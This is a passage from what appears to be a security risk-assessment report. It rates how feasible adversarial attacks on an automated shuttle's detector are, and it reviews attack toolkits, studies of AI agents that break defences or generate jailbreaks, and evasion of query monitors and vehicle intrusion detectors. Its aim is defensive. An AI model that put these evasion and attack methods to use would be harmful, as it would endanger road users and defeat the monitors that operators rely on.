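Foolbox is narrower. PyPI's *Foolbox* page describes it as a way to easily run attacks on models built with PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, the main programming frameworks for neural networks. CleverHans supports the same three frameworks and includes tutorials on attacks using small, standard image sets.

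PyRIT and garak are tools for attacking language models, so they are relevant to the passenger assistant in Path C. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. It now has a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists automated scans and attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation. Talluri (2026) estimates in *Auto-ART* that garak covers about 100 attack vectors.

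These tools leave a lot of work to the user. The image libraries attack a model that the user has loaded, and the attacker in Path A does not have the shuttle's network, so they need to find or train a substitute. They also have to choose the training images, decide how much the patch should tolerate changes in distance and light, print it and test it in front of a camera. The language-model testers send prompts and score the answers, but the user has to know which answers would do harm in this shuttle. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft's caveat that PyRIT "is not a replacement for manual red teaming" and instead assists people who already have expertise. Some newer tools automate more of the judgement. Talluri's Auto-ART has more than 50 attacks and selects the next one based on earlier results.

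Some of these tools are much better maintained than others. PyRIT is in active development. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to September, and notes that version 1.0.0 added techniques from garak. ART has slowed down. Its latest release in pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* is 1.20.1, from July 2025, and when OpenTrain checked the code in June 2026, it had last changed in December 2025. Version 1.20.1 also has a security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, one of its components can run hidden code when it loads a malicious model file, so developers who test downloaded models with ART should isolate the machine. PyUp dates the latest version of Foolbox to March 2024. CleverHans looks the most neglected, since the tested environments in SourcePulse's *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab* are Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, both several years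 out of date.

An abandoned toolkit takes longer to install, but its attacks still work on models that nobody has hardened against them. People also keep using such toolkits. More than two years after its last release, Foolbox had about 5,700 downloads in a month, according to code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*. ART had about 27,700. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, and most of the human users are presumably researchers and developers, so the numbers are weak evidence about attackers.

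### How long a non-specialist needs

Nobody seems to have published a study measuring how long non-specialists take with these toolkits. This gap matters because the difference between a week and a month is 3 points in Annex G, which can decide the rating.

The available figures don't include the hours a person spends getting the software to run, which may matter more than computing time. CERT/CC put the effort needed to fool a model at anything from seconds to weeks, but this was computing time on ordinary hardware. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 211 papers that proposed defences against adversarial images and came with code. The vast majority of the code still failed to run after a few hours of manual work, mostly because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, and the final set had 46 papers. The researchers specialise in this field, so a newcomer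 could easily lose several days to an old or poorly documented program. A documented library that already supports the target's type of detector should take much less time, and a week seems a fair guess for someone who can program and has trained a network before.

The smart-card guidance is more useful for rating expertise. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings where a manual explains how. An expert can implement an attack from a newly published paper, or redesign one for a target with unusual countermeasures. Running ART on a supported detector is proficient work by this definition, while getting it to work on an unsupported one may take an expert. Under the guidance, evaluators should also distinguish procedures that exist only inside their own laboratory from those available outside. A shuttle developer whose security team has written a good patch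 generator should not assume that attackers have it too.

The equipment rating changes least. The guidance classes simple attack scripts and high-end graphics cards as standard equipment, along with most things that cost up to €10,000. An evaluator can count complex software that an attacker develops for the purpose as bespoke equipment, or count the work of developing it under time and expertise, but should not do both. The original rating of Path A counts the programming under time and expertise, so its equipment score is 0 with or without the toolkits.

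### AI systems that write attacks

An attacker can also ask an AI system to do the programming. Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how well this works. They gave each AI agent the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and counted the defence as broken if the agent's changes to the images cut the defended model's accuracy by more than half. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but 13 per cent of 51 defences in their original research code. The best agent on the original code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21 per cent.

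The better agent got 31 of the 51 defences to accept an image and return a prediction. It made 22 of them differentiable, which an attacker needs to calculate which pixel changes will do most damage. A simple one-step attack then worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. So 29 of the agent's 40 failures came before it had used any attack algorithm. Toolkits supply these algorithms, which were not the main obstacle for this agent.

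A complete run over all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, or less than an hour per defence, and cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Results improved within four months. In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises and 37 per cent of the real defences. Those models are now more than a year old and newer ones program far better, so 37 per cent is best read as a lower bound.

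By 2026 agents were also improving the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models and a script that scored new ones, and let them make a hundred attempts. The agents' best method succeeded in up to 80 per cent of cases against a model that screens harmful requests, compared with less than 50 per cent for existing methods. Another, which they had developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, where the best earlier automated method reached 82 per cent. However, the agents did much worse without the library, and most of their progress came from recombining and tuning what was in it. Public attack code thus helps AI systems much as it helps people. The attacks needed white-box access, and the researchers were specialists with a computing cluster,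 so the result doesn't show what a layman could do.

Attacks can also succeed without white-box methods. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025), language models disguised malicious apps from detection software, with a success rate of up to 97 per cent with at most ten tries per app. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacking model found failures in leading language models within days, without a human expert. None of these experiments involved a printed object in a street, where each failed attempt requires a new print and another trip.

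The effort an attack takes can rise as well as fall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that safeguards on leading AI systems can still be broken consistently, but that developers have made this take much more effort. An assessor should therefore check the particular target before deducting points because of AI.

Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, propose a separate score for AI assistance. Each step of an attack scores 0 if a ready-made AI tool exists for it, 1 if there is no tool but there is data to train one, 2 if there is neither but the data can be generated automatically, and 3 otherwise. The lowest score of any step becomes the score of the whole attack. They designed the method for attacks on ordinary software and have not validated it, and taking the minimum is a poor fit for Path A. AI can write the code for the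 patch, so the attack would score 0 even though somebody still has to test the print and put it up. It is worth asking at each step whether a ready-made tool exists, but in the points method the answer belongs under elapsed time and expertise, because a separate AI factor would count the same saving twice.

### Re-rating the roadside patch

Suppose the shuttle uses a detector from a family that ART supports. The attacker can program but has never attacked a model before. They install the library, train a substitute detector, generate a patch and test a few prints, using an AI assistant to fix errors in the code. If this takes up to a week, elapsed time falls from 4 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 3. Knowledge of the target stays at 7, because a toolkit contains no information about this shuttle, and the other two factors don't change either. The total for Path A falls from 4 + 6 + 7 +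 1 + 0 = 18 to 1 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 12, which raises its feasibility rating from medium to high.

The new rating is only just robust. High feasibility ends at 13 points, so both factors have to fall:

| Attacker in Path A | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, up to a month, no public code | (4, 6, 7, 1, 0) = 18 | medium |
| Proficient, up to a month with a toolkit | (4, 3, 7, 1, 0) = 15 | medium |
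| Expert, up to a week with a toolkit | (1, 6, 7, 1, 0) = 15 | medium |
| Proficient, up to a week with a toolkit | (1, 3, 7, 1, 0) = 12 | high |
| Layman with a finished patch for this detector | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = 1 | high |

The third row covers attacks whose code exists but which only an expert can adapt, such as Breier and Hou's electromagnetic attack. A follower who repeats it still gets 6 points for expertise, because they have to find the position and timing of the pulse again for each new target, however well the first attacker described the method. The equivalent for the shuttle would be a detector with a custom design that no toolkit can load, or one that processes the image in a way that blocks the usual calculation of pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues say that getting around such obstacles is often the hardest step of an attack, and many of their agents' attempts failed at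 this step.

A developer might claim this case for every product, since every product has something unusual about it. An assessor who keeps the 6 points should name the part of the detector that requires an expert and have somebody check that a current AI agent can't handle it. The check needs only an engineer with no background in attacks, working for a week with a toolkit and an agent. The log of that week would also be better evidence for the elapsed-time value than anything published so far.

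## Rating knowledge of the target when models can be queried or imitated

Annex G gives up to 11 points for knowledge of the target, because an attacker who needs secret design data has to be an insider or get it from one. In Path A, confidential details of the shuttle's detector account for 7 of the 12 points that remain once the attacker has a toolkit. But an attacker can often fool a model without design data. They can attack a substitute that imitates the model and rely on transferability, or they can send inputs to the model itself and learn from the outputs. Both methods make other demands on the attacker, so the assessor has to identify those demands and decide which factor to enter them under.

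### Attacking a substitute

According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a substitute model only has to perform the same task as its target. A substitute for the shuttle's detector may therefore use a different technique or different training data. A patch made using the substitute may still fool the shuttle's detector because both models learned the same fragile cues from their data, or because the same small changes to an image increase the error of both.

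How often this works depends heavily on the substitute. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors to classify images of faces as real or manipulated, combining six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They altered 2,000 manipulated images to fool each detector in turn, then tested the altered images on the other 59. The attacks succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on average against the detector used to make them. Against the others, the average was 7 per cent for AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods, and 20 per cent for an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

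With AutoAttack, transfer improved by 22 percentage points when the two models shared an architecture. With the other attack, it improved by 21 points when they shared pretraining and by 19 when they shared training data. Many developers start from a public pretrained model, so an attacker who correctly guesses which one gets part of the benefit of inside knowledge without having any.

Attackers can also use more than one substitute. Mamede and colleagues counted how often at least one of many altered versions of an image fooled the target. The success rate was 64 per cent even when they excluded every substitute that had the target's architecture or had been trained on all the target's manipulated training images. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the attacker has 60 to 80 versions of each image (30 or 40 substitutes times two attacks) and can find out which one works. Someone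 uploading fakes to a website could try them all, but someone putting up patches at a crossing would have to print and test each one. Most of these detectors were also mediocre at recognising manipulations they had not been trained on, which may have made them easier to fool.

Studies of driving models also show that an attack's transfer depends on the pair of models. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a patch made on one driving model scored 100 per cent on one of the study's success measures against a related model that processes images with the same type of network. This test represented an attacker whose copy of the software is out of date. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches on traffic signs transferred between academic recognition models at rates of up to 74 per cent, but one of the four models resisted. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous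 Vehicles*, describe a poster on the road surface that makes several detectors detect objects that are not there. However, protection that the substitute lacks can stop an attack from transferring. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transferred poorly when the substitute had a weak filter for cleaning images and the target had a stronger one.

The clearest failures come from an older test on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published sticker attacks that hide traffic signs. The researchers designed the stickers using two public types of detector as substitutes for the cars' own systems, then drove four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 past the signs. In 28 of 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car, the car recognised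 the sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between academic models. The attack with the best published rate, 90 per cent, failed on every car. The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. One of them used the attack with the worst published rate, 19 per cent.

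Part of this gap is unrelated to transferability. Three of the four cars remember a sign once they have detected it, so a sticker has to hide it throughout the approach. Still, the test shows that a transfer rate between academic models is poor evidence about a particular product. Each sticker either always worked or never did, so putting up a failed one again would not have helped, but changing the attack or the substitute model sometimes did. An attacker who had prepared all six stickers for each of the five sign functions tested would have defeated one function.

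### Learning from the outputs

An attacker who can send inputs to the target doesn't need an imitation of it. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker repeatedly changes part of an image and keeps each change that lowers the score for the correct label. If the target returns only a label, most small changes to the image don't change the label, so the attacker starts with changes large enough to make the label wrong and gradually reduces them while keeping it wrong.

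Label-only attacks used to take many queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still puts the number at up to tens of thousands. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer. It starts from a pattern of changes that image models tend to be sensitive to, and adjusts it in blocks that follow the pattern. It fooled a standard classifier on 55 per cent of images with a limit of 50 queries per image, and on 97.5 per cent with a limit of 1,000. Half of the successes under the higher limit took 36 queries or fewer. HopSkipJump, a well-known method from 2020, succeeded on 20.5 per cent of images with the same limit of 1,000.

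The method also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, with success rates of 75 to 100 per cent and a median of 21 to 23 queries. On an object detector, which is closer to what the shuttle uses, the best variant succeeded on 43.5 per cent of images within 50 queries. But against a model trained on adversarial examples, the attack still failed on about half of the images after 1,000 queries, and on one large model it succeeded on every image only when the limit was 40,000. So "tens of thousands" is still right for the hardest images but a bad estimate for a typical one. In the classification tests, any wrong label counted as a success, and the researchers sent digital files, not photographs of printed objects.

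The shuttle gives an attacker much less to work with. Its detector has no public interface, so the attacker sees only whether the vehicle brakes. To test one patch, they have to print it, stand a dummy at the crossing and wait for the next shuttle. If a shuttle passes every ten minutes, 36 tests take six hours. Running 1,000 tests would take about 167 hours of service, and someone would surely notice.

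Printing can also reverse which of the two approaches works better. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on eight models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On digital images, attacks that queried the target were mostly more effective than attacks made on a substitute. When the researchers printed and scanned the altered ballots, four of the eight models correctly classified every ballot from the five query attacks. But one of the three substitute attacks, which used a substitute trained on printed and scanned ballots with labels from the target, cut the accuracy of the same four models to between 52 and 69 per cent.

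For Path A, this suggests that a substitute is the more practical option, and that the attacker should train it on pictures from a similar camera. The evidence is weak because the other two substitute attacks hardly worked on the same four models, and because scanning a sheet of paper is much more predictable than filming a street.

### Rate limits, hidden scores and spare units

Developers can make querying harder, and they will want credit for it in the rating. Most measures that do this affect how long the attacker needs access to the target, which is part of the window of opportunity, but not all of them should earn points there.

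A rate limit makes the attacker wait. If an online service allows 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 20,000 queries takes 200 days, which scores 19 points for elapsed time in Annex G. An attack that needs 1,000 queries takes ten days (4 points), and one that needs 36 ends on the first day (0 points). A limit that was a strong defence against the older attacks therefore does little against the typical newer one, and someone with ten accounts can cut the wait to a tenth. The wait counts as elapsed time. An assessor who also raises the window of opportunity from "unlimited" to "moderate" because the attacker needs ten days of access counts those days twice. Separate points for the window are justified only if the attacker risks losing access.

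An attacker who queries the model risks detection if the operator watches for attacks, since the queries are usually small variations on one image. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight, a defence that looks for sets of similar queries. It caught older attacks in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, usually within about ten queries. When the researchers added random noise to their own queries, Blacklight caught none of them, and the attack still succeeded on 43 per cent of images within 100 queries. An assessor who gives points for monitoring should therefore ask which attacks the operator has tested it on.

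Hiding the confidence scores forces the attacker to use a label-only method. In digital tests by Acharya and colleagues, this made a large difference for some models. An attack that saw the scores cut one small network's accuracy from 100 per cent to 0.4 per cent, while the best label-only attack cut it to 27 per cent. For two larger models, both kinds of attack left accuracy at about 50 per cent. The comparison also favours the attack with scores, which was allowed 60,000 queries, against 10,000 for the label-only attacks. Hiding the scores increases the number of queries needed but does not make the scores secret design data, so the assessor should estimate the extra queries and convert them to time.

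A spare unit removes most of these obstacles. If the attacker can buy the shuttle's camera module as a replacement part, they can test patches on a workbench with no rate limit or monitoring. At ten images a second, 1,000 queries take less than two minutes. They may also find a way to read the scores, or copy the whole model from the module's memory and make a white-box attack. The purchase belongs under window of opportunity, not equipment, because that factor already covers the number of samples an attack needs. If anyone can order the part, the window stays "easy". If the manufacturer supplies it only to a few registered workshops, "difficult" may be right. Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to buy anything. Wang and colleagues, for example, borrowed or rented their four cars.

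### Counting missing knowledge once

In all these cases, the attacker replaces knowledge of the target with other resources. Training a substitute takes time and some skill, querying the target takes time and access, and using a spare unit takes access. Attackers can also combine these methods to trade one factor for another. For example, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses a substitute to reduce the number of queries to the target. Adding one point for missing knowledge and another for the work of getting around it would count the same difficulty twice.

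The 12-point rating of Path A contains this mistake. The attacker spends part of the week training a substitute detector, and also has confidential details of the real one. Those details would give the attacker less reason to train a substitute, and they aren't needed if the substitute is good.

Assessors can avoid this by describing one complete attacker at a time. For each attacker, the assessor decides how that attacker learns enough about the model and gives points only for that method. The attack path takes the rating of the attacker for whom the attack is easiest. Assessors should not combine the highest value of each factor from different attackers, because the combined rating would not describe any of them.

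### A lane-keeping attack from recorded traffic

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), a paper from Ohio State University, uses the five factors to rate an attack with and without design data. The attack falsifies sensor data on a vehicle's internal network rather than altering an image, and the learned models it evades are intrusion detectors that monitor the network. The researchers tested it only in simulation, on a light electric vehicle at 20 km/h, and averaged three runs.

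The vehicle's lane-keeping controller steers by a sensor reading of the distance from the middle of the lane. The attacker has a position on the network between this sensor and the controller, and changes only this reading. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker records normal traffic and fits a standard statistical model to it. The model predicts the next distance from the last 40 values of the distance, the steering command and the vehicle's rate of turn.
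2. The attacker measures how far the predictions usually miss. This shows how much deviation looks normal, and the estimate came within 1 per cent of the true value.
3. During the attack, the attacker replaces each reading with the predicted one plus an offset, which grows gradually to eight times the normal deviation.

Because the offset grows slowly, the controller treats it as real movement and steers to correct it, so the vehicle leaves the lane while its reported position stays inside.

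The vehicle ended up about 1.25 m off course in a lane with a half-width of 0.9 m, and was outside the lane for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. When ud din and Ahmed then gave the attacker the vehicle's equations of motion and the controller's filter settings, the vehicle again ended up about 1.25 m off course and spent 9.2 seconds outside the lane.

The network had seven monitors, each set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of normal readings. Five were intrusion detectors built with machine learning. No monitor raised an alarm on more than 2.4 per cent of readings during the attack without design data, or on more than 2.2 per cent during the attack with it. Cruder attacks that also pushed the vehicle out of its lane, such as replaying old readings or sending random ones, set off at least one monitor on 66 to 100 per cent of readings.

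The two attacks therefore do the same harm and are about equally hard to detect, but their ratings are two levels apart:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | high |
| Design data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | low |

An assessor who knew only the attack with design data would have rated the threat low, so the study gives good reason to ask whether a simpler attack would also work. The 13-point gap between the two ratings is less convincing. Knowledge accounts for only 7 points. The other 6 arise because the paper assumes that the attacker with design data needs up to a month and expert skill, while the other attacker needs a week and moderate skill. The paper gives reasons for the lower values, but none for the month. The attacks differ only in where the prediction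 comes from, and an attacker who already has the equations doesn't have to estimate them. If the extra time is for obtaining the design data, the rating counts that data twice, as knowledge and as time. If the attack with design data were given the same time and expertise as the simpler one, its sum would be 1 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 15, or medium.

Both ratings also depend on how hard it is to get between the sensor and the controller. The rating of moderate that ud din and Ahmed give the window of opportunity covers both the recording and the position on the network. If an attacker would have to take the vehicle apart, "difficult" might be fairer, and the simpler attack would then score 14 points, or medium. None of the five factors accounts for whether a monitor notices the attack, so the researchers also propose a risk formula that does.

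### Path A without inside knowledge

In Path A, the attacker who trains a substitute needs no confidential details of the detector. With a toolkit and up to a week of work, the points are (1, 3, 0, 1, 0), which sum to 5. The feasibility rating was already high at 12 points, so it stays the same, and a reader who sees only the rating won't notice the 7-point drop.

The loss matters when the developer tries to lower the rating. At 12 points, making the detector so unusual that only an expert could attack it would add 3 points and lower the rating to medium. At 5 points, the rating would stay high even if the attacker also had to work for a month, because the score would be only 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11.

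A developer may reply that patches from a substitute don't work on this detector, and the tests on production cars show that this can be true. But the 7 points for knowledge don't automatically return, because the attacker may have other options:

| Attacker in Path A | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a patch on a substitute | (1, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 5 | high |
| Uses several substitutes and tests the patches on a spare unit that anyone can buy | (4, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 8 | high |
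| Uses several substitutes and tests the patches on passing shuttles for some weeks | (4, 3, 0, 4, 0) = 11 | high |
| Has confidential details of the detector | (1, 3, 7, 1, 0) = 12 | high |
| Uses several substitutes and tests the patches on a spare unit that is very hard to get | (4, 3, 0, 10, 0) = 17 | medium |

To justify a medium rating, the developer would have to rule out the first four attackers. It would have to show that patches made using substitute models fail against the detector, control the sale of spare units, and make it likely that staff would spot weeks of trials in the street. It would also have to keep the detector's details strictly confidential, which would raise the fourth attacker's score from 12 to 16.

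Of these, the failure of substitutes is the easiest to test, but the result can easily mislead, because the target will look safe if the developer tries only one substitute and it is unsuitable. No developer can try every substitute. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest trying at least three, including some that process images much as the target does and some that process them very differently. They measure this similarity by comparing the internal activity of two networks on the same inputs. They did not test their proposal experimentally, but it fits the results for deepfake detectors, where a low average hid the few substitutes that worked well. For the shuttle, the test should include the public model from which the developer trained the detector, since an attacker is likely to try that one early.

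## Deciding how much laboratory attacks count in the field

An attacker who makes a patch on a substitute model scores only 5 points in Path A, but the patch does no harm unless it also works against a moving shuttle. Researchers disagree about how many published attacks would work in such conditions. Sceptics say the literature assumes access, precision and repeated tries that real attackers lack or don't need. Others answer that attacks have worked on cars anyone can buy, and that a shortage of recorded incidents proves little. The points measure only the attacker's effort, so an assessor has to work out which of these arguments concern that effort.

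### The sceptics' case

Most academic attacks on image models calculate or estimate gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, doubt that criminals do this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

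This sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would exclude any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, which is what a good gradient attack would produce. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that their evidence does not settle whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their complaint about how researchers measure effort is better supported, and it matters more for a rating. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work. Attack papers usually counted queries instead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winning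 team last. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. So an assessor who reads that an attack takes 50 queries still doesn't know how many days to enter under elapsed time.

Survey evidence on access also supports the sceptics. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access in their systems. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1 per cent of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6 per cent. More than a third of respondents allowed no queries, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Only 5 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven black-box attacks in their comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, although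 each of the six attack types they studied was possible somewhere in the sample.

These percentages don't apply to the shuttle. Fewer than one in ten respondents worked for a carmaker or automotive supplier, and the questions were about access that a company grants. The shuttle's operator gives nobody access to the detector. Anyone on the pavement can still put a picture in front of its camera, but they can't quickly find out how the model responded.

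Work in other fields partly supports the sceptics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) reports that common testing mistakes have led the literature to overstate how well black-box attacks work on cloud services. But in their 2026 tests, Liu and colleagues fooled four commercial image-labelling services with a few dozen queries. Attackers can also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes random changes and keeps the best one. This attacker may need more tries than one with gradients, which would add to the elapsed time.

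### When a simpler attack exists

Even if real attackers prefer simple tactics, this is no reason to lower a feasibility rating. If a simpler tactic does the same harm, the threat scenario has an easier attack path, and the easiest path determines the rating.

In the shuttle's case, someone could park a van or hang a banner so that the camera can't see people stepping onto the crossing. This takes no skill or preparation, so the points are (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = 1, and feasibility is high. The assessor should list it as a separate path because it needs a different defence. The shuttle can slow down wherever something blocks its view, which it has to do anyway because drivers sometimes block the view unintentionally. Slowing down for blocked views doesn't help against a patch that makes the detector miss a pedestrian in plain view, because there is no obstruction to detect.

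In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) ranked attacks by practicality. They sorted the attacks in 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 into eight types, scored each type for ease of deployment, stealth and cost, and multiplied the three scores. Ordinary printed pictures of road users or other objects scored highest at 1, followed by patches at 0.67 and stickers that cover a whole vehicle at 0.44. Lasers, projected light and sound scored lowest at 0.04. A laser set-up can cost about $10,000 and is visible to everyone in the street.

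They call the product the likelihood that an attacker will use the method, which can't be right, since a likelihood of 1 would mean certainty. They also say that they chose the values subjectively. The product is still useful as a rough ranking of effort and visibility, and it puts the attack in Path A near the top. The top-ranked attack uses a picture of a pedestrian and requires no machine learning, but it would make the shuttle stop when no one is there, which is a different threat scenario from hitting a pedestrian.

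### What incident records can show

An attack gets into an incident database only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. After a collision at the crossing, investigators would find that the shuttle had failed to detect a pedestrian, which sometimes happens without an attack. The patch might be gone by then. If people recognise and record one attack in fifty, the chance that twenty attacks leave no record is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

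There were also few automated vehicles to attack when Apruzzese and colleagues searched in 2022. Practitioners know of cases that the public may not. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people working with AI reported real-world evasion and poisoning attacks.

A recorded attack on a similar product is much more useful to an assessor than a search that finds none, because it proves that somebody completed the attack path. The record often identifies who did it and what they used. Assessors should also check MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which labels its case studies as incidents or exercises. An exercise doesn't show how often criminals attack, but it can be good evidence of how much effort an attack takes.

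*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels of concreteness for research on AI security, from theory unconnected to any application to a vulnerability exploited in practice. If assessors noted such a level next to each source behind a rating, later readers could more easily tell a benchmark result from a road test.

### Tests on production cars

In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used small stickers to guide a Tesla Model S into the lane for oncoming traffic. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), they had first tried to make a lane marking disappear, but this worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would notice them. They concluded that the car was good at recognising lanes, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. They then created a false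 line by putting a few stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its right-hand lane line and followed them to the wrong side of the road.

The researchers had full control of the car's driving computer, so they could feed pictures to its neural network and read the output. Someone repeating the attack needs no such access. The lab says the lane attack works without breaking into the target car and that the materials are easy to get. If a team like this works for more than a month, it scores 17 points for time and 6 for expertise, and those 23 points alone mean low feasibility. Someone who copies the attack using a photograph of the stickers and a similar intersection scores about 1 point.

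The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* quotes Tesla's reply that the researchers had altered the physical environment around the car, and adds that drivers still have to step in when Autopilot makes a mistake. A driver's ability to step in affects controllability but does not make the attack any harder, and the shuttle has no driver.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, also from 2019, reported that printed signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The two demonstrations show that such attacks can work outside the laboratory. They can't show how many cars are vulnerable, because each involved a single product and researchers seldom publish failures.

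The test of four cars by Wang and colleagues, in which 28 of 30 combinations failed, is better evidence of how laboratory attacks perform in the field. None of the three sticker attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. On academic models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of cases, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent in the original papers, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures on the cars. Bad luck is also unlikely to explain them, because the 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs. Three failed runs would be weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row.

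The tests took place on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and the steady light helped the attacker. But the cars drove at 5 mph, which gave them plenty of time to detect each sign. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here, so success against one product is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

Wang and colleagues also did not adjust their stickers to the cars, so their test only measured what a low-effort attacker achieves, like the one who scores 5 points in Path A. An attacker who borrows a car and keeps changing the sticker until it works would do more work and probably succeed more often.

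Some newer attacks have impressive results but have not been tested on a production car. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker drives in front of the target vehicle and shows it a changing series of patches on a display. In simulation, this led the target to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes. The physical tests used a DonkeyCar, a small model car that is very different from a commercial vehicle with its maker's own safeguards.

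In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers and called for more realistic evaluations and more studies of whole systems. They rated the exposure and severity of attacks but, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, did not do a complete TARA. *SoK* (2024) comes closer by rating 35 papers on camera attacks for impact and feasibility, using categories from ISO/SAE 21434. Such ratings depend on what the papers report, and few report what an attack on a complete vehicle would require.

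### Why a fooled model may not mislead the vehicle

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a model miss more than 70 per cent of objects had no effect on the vehicle's driving. Several factors can make an attack on a model less effective on the road.

Angle, distance and light are the best documented differences between laboratory and field conditions. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a method for making stickers that fool sign recognition. They had white-box access to the model. GRAPHITE optimises a sticker over 100 variations of the image, such as different viewpoints and lighting, so that it keeps working in the street. The published version fooled the model on 77.5 per cent of variations, and their reproduction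 did so on 75.4 per cent. With a different set of variations, the figure fell to 55 per cent.

They then tested how single changes affected a sticker that worked 70 per cent of the time:

| Change to the image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Darker | 54% |
| Brighter | 35% |
| Different perspective | 23% |
| Several changes combined | 7–18% |

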